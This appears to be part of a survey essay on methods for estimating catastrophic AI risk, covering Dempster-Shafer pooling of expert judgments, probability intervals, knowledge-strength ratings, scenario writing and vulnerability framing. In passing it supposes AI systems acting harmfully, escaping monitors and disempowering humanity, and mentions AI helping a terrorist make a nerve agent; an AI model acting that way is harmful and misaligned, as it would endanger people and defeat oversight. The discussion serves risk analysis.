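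Lohn's appendix works through both possibilities for two hypothetical experts, A, who estimates 15%, and B, who estimates 20%. In the version where they conflict, neither assigns any weight to ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each of A's numbers by each of B's.

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
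| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71 so that it adds up to 1. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Under both rules, Belief is lower than either expert's own figure because they treat each expert as a separate source of strong evidence against a catastrophe.

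If the remainder represents ignorance instead, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined Belief is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%, and Plausibility is 100%. Belief is about eight to ten times as high as before, although the experts' stated figures have not changed. An analyst who fills in the missing numbers without asking the experts is therefore making the most important judgement in the calculation.

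Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each had the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8], Dempster's rule would raise the combined Belief to 89%, which would be far too high if all ten had relied on the same three papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's numbers to a fractional power and then multiplies them, and works much like an average. For two experts who each have 70% ignorance and whose Beliefs are 4.5% and 6%, pooling gives a Belief of 5.2%, compared with 7.8% under Dempster's rule. Researchers who study AI risk read much of the same work, so pooling seems the better choice for most of them.

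Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes, and cites *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986). In Zadeh's example, one doctor is almost sure that a patient has meningitis and another is almost sure that it is concussion, but each leaves a small chance of a brain tumour. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through a version in which each doctor gives 90% to their own diagnosis and 10% to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the other 0.99 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.01 by 0.01, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour 1% and assigns the other 99% to ignorance.

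The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose one expert is 90% certain of extinction, another is 90% certain of a good future, and both give 10% to a permanent dictatorship. Combining their views with Dempster's rule would give the dictatorship a Belief of 100%. Using ordinary probabilities instead of Belief and Plausibility would not necessarily help. If neither expert admits any ignorance, treating their probabilities as independent evidence and combining them with Bayes' theorem gives the same result.

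Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that an analyst should check for conflict first, or allow for unreliable sources. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, which favours a rival rule, objects that no theory determines in advance when the result is trustworthy, and that both doctors may be equally reliable. *DSmT* similarly says that a defence by Haenni solves only a modified version of the example. If we treat each doctor as only 90% reliable, the tumour's Belief under Dempster's rule falls from 100% to 13%, and meningitis and concussion get 41% each. This is far more sensible, but a result that changes so much after such a modest adjustment is a poor basis for policy. When experts disagree as sharply as they do about AI, it would be better to publish their separate triplets.

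### Intervals and the decision rules they need

An analyst can also give a range of probabilities. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, use the example of [0.05, 0.3]. The range means that the analyst's knowledge does not justify being more precise. It does not mean that the true probability is between 5% and 30%, since Aven and colleagues hold that a degree of belief has no true value. Kaplan and Garrick's family of risk curves differs because it describes uncertainty about an actual frequency.

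Aven and colleagues note that a probability interval is normally based on stronger knowledge than a precise probability, but is less informative about what experts think. At the extreme, an interval from 0 to 100% is useless, even though anyone can defend it.

If a policy's threshold falls inside the interval, officials need another rule to decide whether to adopt the policy. For example, the hypothetical $50 trillion halt to AI development would remove half the risk. If the loss from extinction is again about $2,310 trillion, the halt is worth its cost when the risk is above 4.3%, a threshold that falls inside an interval of 1% to 7%.

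| Rule | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the better worst case | At 7%, the expected cost is $131 trillion with the halt and $162 trillion without it | Halt |
| Minimize the largest possible regret | Halting could be a mistake worth $38 trillion (at 1%), and not halting a mistake worth $31 trillion (at 7%) | No halt |
| Act only if every probability in the interval supports it | The halt is better at 7% and worse at 1% | No change |

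The first two rules still depend, in effect, on a single probability. For a choice like this one, planning for the worst case amounts to assuming a 7% risk, and minimizing regret amounts to assuming the midpoint, 4%. The third rule avoids this but favours whatever policy is already in place, so if the world had already halted AI development, it would favour continuing the halt. The choice among the rules is largely about how cautious to be, which the evidence cannot settle.

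The same difficulty arises with Belief and Plausibility. An official with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would reject the halt based on Belief and approve it based on Plausibility. Lohn warns that the two numbers are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined conflicting expert judgments, so rules for intervals may not apply to them.

### Strength-of-knowledge ratings

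In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Flage and Aven keep the single probability and add ratings of the assumptions behind it. In their view, a probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty about the world, such as how gas will spread after a leak, and is not itself uncertain. The analyst rates each such factor for how uncertain it is and how much it affects the conclusion.

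| Rating | Uncertainty | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Good understanding, reasonable assumptions, plenty of reliable data and broad agreement among experts | Only unrealistically large changes would alter the conclusion |
| Moderate | Something in between, such as good understanding but crude models | Relatively large changes would alter it |
| Significant | Poor understanding, strong simplifications, missing or unreliable data, or disagreement among experts | Relatively small changes would alter it |

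A minor uncertainty rating requires all four of its conditions, while any one of the four problems is enough for a significant rating.

Flage and Aven give the example of an offshore installation where leaking gas might ignite. The best available model of how the gas would spread is crude. They would still have the analyst report a probability of ignition, but list the spread of gas beside it as an uncertain factor. A very uncertain factor may have only a minor effect on the risk if the conclusion hardly depends on it.

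The uncertainty about extinction caused by AI is clearly significant, so the first rating adds little. The sensitivity rating is more useful because it depends on the decision. Suppose an analyst estimates the risk at 10%. The hypothetical $10 billion research programme is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.04%, so the estimate would have to be 250 times too high to undermine the case for it. The estimate would only have to be about 2.3 times too high to undermine the case for the halt. An official could reasonably rely on the same poor estimate to fund the research but not to impose the halt.

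The ratings can also show when an estimate over an unlimited future is unreliable. In Thorstad's calculations, the value of prevention depends heavily on the risk that remains after the time of perils, and that later risk would rate as significant on both scales. Readers would then know not to trust the total, but the ratings would not help them find a better one.

In the slides *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven (2019) proposes a test under which food is safe if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough. A company could then not claim that a product is safe merely because nobody has studied it. However, both continuing AI development and halting it could fail this test, since the long-term effects of either are poorly understood.

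### Dark Speculation

The methods above need someone to name the catastrophe first. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned about catastrophes that nobody has imagined. They divide events into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They propose moving events steadily out of the last group by writing stories about them.

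An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens. The agency adds these estimates to those for catastrophes that have already occurred, publishes the story and the revised total, and starts again with a new story.

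The model for this is an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one attack, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

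If λ is how often a type of catastrophe happens and ξ is its average severity, the expected loss per year is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

Suppose the underwriters think that a type of attack will happen once in 200 years and kill 4,000 people, an average of 20 deaths a year. An analyst who relies only on past events would count none of these deaths. An analyst who has a 10% chance of thinking of the attack independently would miss an average of 18 of the 20 deaths.

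Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write the disaster stories and another to estimate their probabilities. The writers' job is to make a disaster vivid, which can make it seem more likely than it is. Sceptical underwriters can correct for this by giving the disaster a very low frequency, but not if they are as frightened as the writers.

The proposal needs insurers to estimate both losses and frequency. The terrorism programme shows that they can estimate losses from a detailed story, but it is weaker evidence that they can estimate how often such attacks will happen, because they mainly estimate losses in it. Frequency is also harder to define. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner, with that exact wind, is practically zero, so the underwriters have to estimate the frequency of a class of similar attacks. The classes must not overlap, or the total will count some attacks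 twice. Carpenter and colleagues accept that estimates for imagined catastrophes cannot be checked against reality. Their model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that these average out to zero, which would be false if underwriters consistently overestimated or underestimated losses from AI.

The proposal limits the event window by requiring a time period for each probability. It does not solve the problem of unbounded losses, because the model assumes finite average severity, which excludes the infinite-mean distributions that Chen and Wang found for several kinds of catastrophe. The model also treats catastrophes as events that can recur at a steady rate, which suits car bombs but not extinction.

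Kaplan and Garrick gave events that nobody has imagined their own line in the table, with a probability. Carpenter and colleagues leave such events out of the estimate and warn that an analyst who has written many stories may become overconfident about what is left. The stories may be most useful for finding ways to intervene. In the subway story, for example, a suspicious request to an AI system could trigger checks on laboratories before anyone makes the nerve agent. An analyst can find that opportunity without a probability, but might need one to decide how much to spend on it.

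### A failure-mode analysis without a number

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki trace how an AI failure could lead to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization or permanent human disempowerment. They do not estimate the risk from AI. In a typical path, an AI system does something harmful, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and humanity cannot recover. At each step, the analyst looks for barriers that could stop the process.

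They also show how the probabilities would fit together if somebody had them. Let p be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe, Q the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens, and g the probability of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe. Then

P(existential catastrophe) = p(1 − Q) + g

Baum's formula, P₁ × P₂, covers only the sudden catastrophe. The term g adds gradual disempowerment, which could be the larger part of the risk. If p is 5%, Q is 98% and g is 1%, the total risk is 1.1%, and only 0.1 percentage points come from the sudden catastrophe.

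Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a safeguard by Q, the chance that humanity recovers from a catastrophe, alone. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would recover and a 2% chance of one from which it would not, so Q is 80%. A safeguard that lowers these chances to 2% and 1% halves the risk of permanent loss, but it also lowers Q to 67%, which would look like a setback if Q were the only measure.

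Researchers can measure some of the smaller probabilities, such as how often monitors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often an intervention then succeeds, and how often an organization recovers from a disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that recovery from local incidents does not directly estimate Q, and that an analyst who has measured only a failure to recover by a chosen date should not report it as a permanent loss. This advice is sound, but it leaves the last and most important step without direct evidence.

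On the size of the loss, they state a condition that many discussions leave implicit. If L is a loss that occurs only in the event E, then

expected loss = P(E) × average loss given E

Sienicki and Sienicki require L to have a finite expectation. Otherwise, as with Taleb and colleagues' infinite harm, expected loss could not be used to distinguish a large risk from a small one. Expected-loss arguments depend on this condition, but stating it does not show that extinction meets it. An analyst could meet it by counting only deaths or by putting an upper limit on utility. Sienicki and Sienicki leave that choice open and say that their equation assigns no agreed value to humanity's future.

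### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think that researchers pay too much attention to spectacular hazards and too little to what makes societies fragile. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake, for example, is a risk only if it could hit buildings or institutions (exposure) that would fail as a result (vulnerability). Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of vulnerability and exposure by how they arise.

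| Origin | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent in human existence | Needing regular food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Inaction, or an indirect effect | Having no asteroid defence programme | Extreme climate change |
| Careless action, or a direct effect | Growing the same few staple crops everywhere | Cutting down forests for farms and cities |
| Deliberate choice | Keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false | Keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence |

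Law can do little about the first kind and much more about the others. The fourth is politically difficult because people have reasons for accepting the danger. Liu and colleagues give the example of New Orleans, which the United States rebuilt after Hurricane Katrina even though the city remained unsafe.

Liu and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that an existential catastrophe can occur without an existential hazard. If a system is fragile enough, a minor shock could start its collapse, and the process might be slow and "boring". They cite past civilizations that declined gradually or fell suddenly after small disturbances. Humanity survived all these collapses, but they suggest that the next one could be worse because once-separate civilizations have merged. Neither this argument nor Kasirzadeh's argument from interconnection shows that a global collapse would be permanent.

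The formula has no units, so nobody can multiply its parts as written. Aven and colleagues list a numerical version that multiplies the probability of the hazard, the probability of exposure if the hazard occurs, and the expected damage if both happen. This version is an expected loss, so it needs a probability for the hazard and fails if the damage has no finite average.

Used without numbers, the approach is most helpful when one measure protects against many hazards. Alternative food sources could keep people alive after a supervolcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, and a government does not have to know which is most likely before investing in them. But it needs some idea of how likely at least one of them is to compare food research with a vaccine programme. For a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the whole region around Earth uninhabitable, resilience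 would not help.

Liu and colleagues also object to counting only events that would destroy humanity within a fairly short time. Without that restriction, overfishing, distrust of governments and many other slow processes also count. Stating a time limit then becomes more important, because over an unlimited period almost any weakness could contribute to some eventual collapse.

They acknowledge that reducing one vulnerability can create another. AI-enhanced surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find and repress its opponents. Their approach would help an analyst notice both effects, but the analyst would still have to judge how likely and how harmful each one is to decide whether the surveillance makes humanity safer overall.
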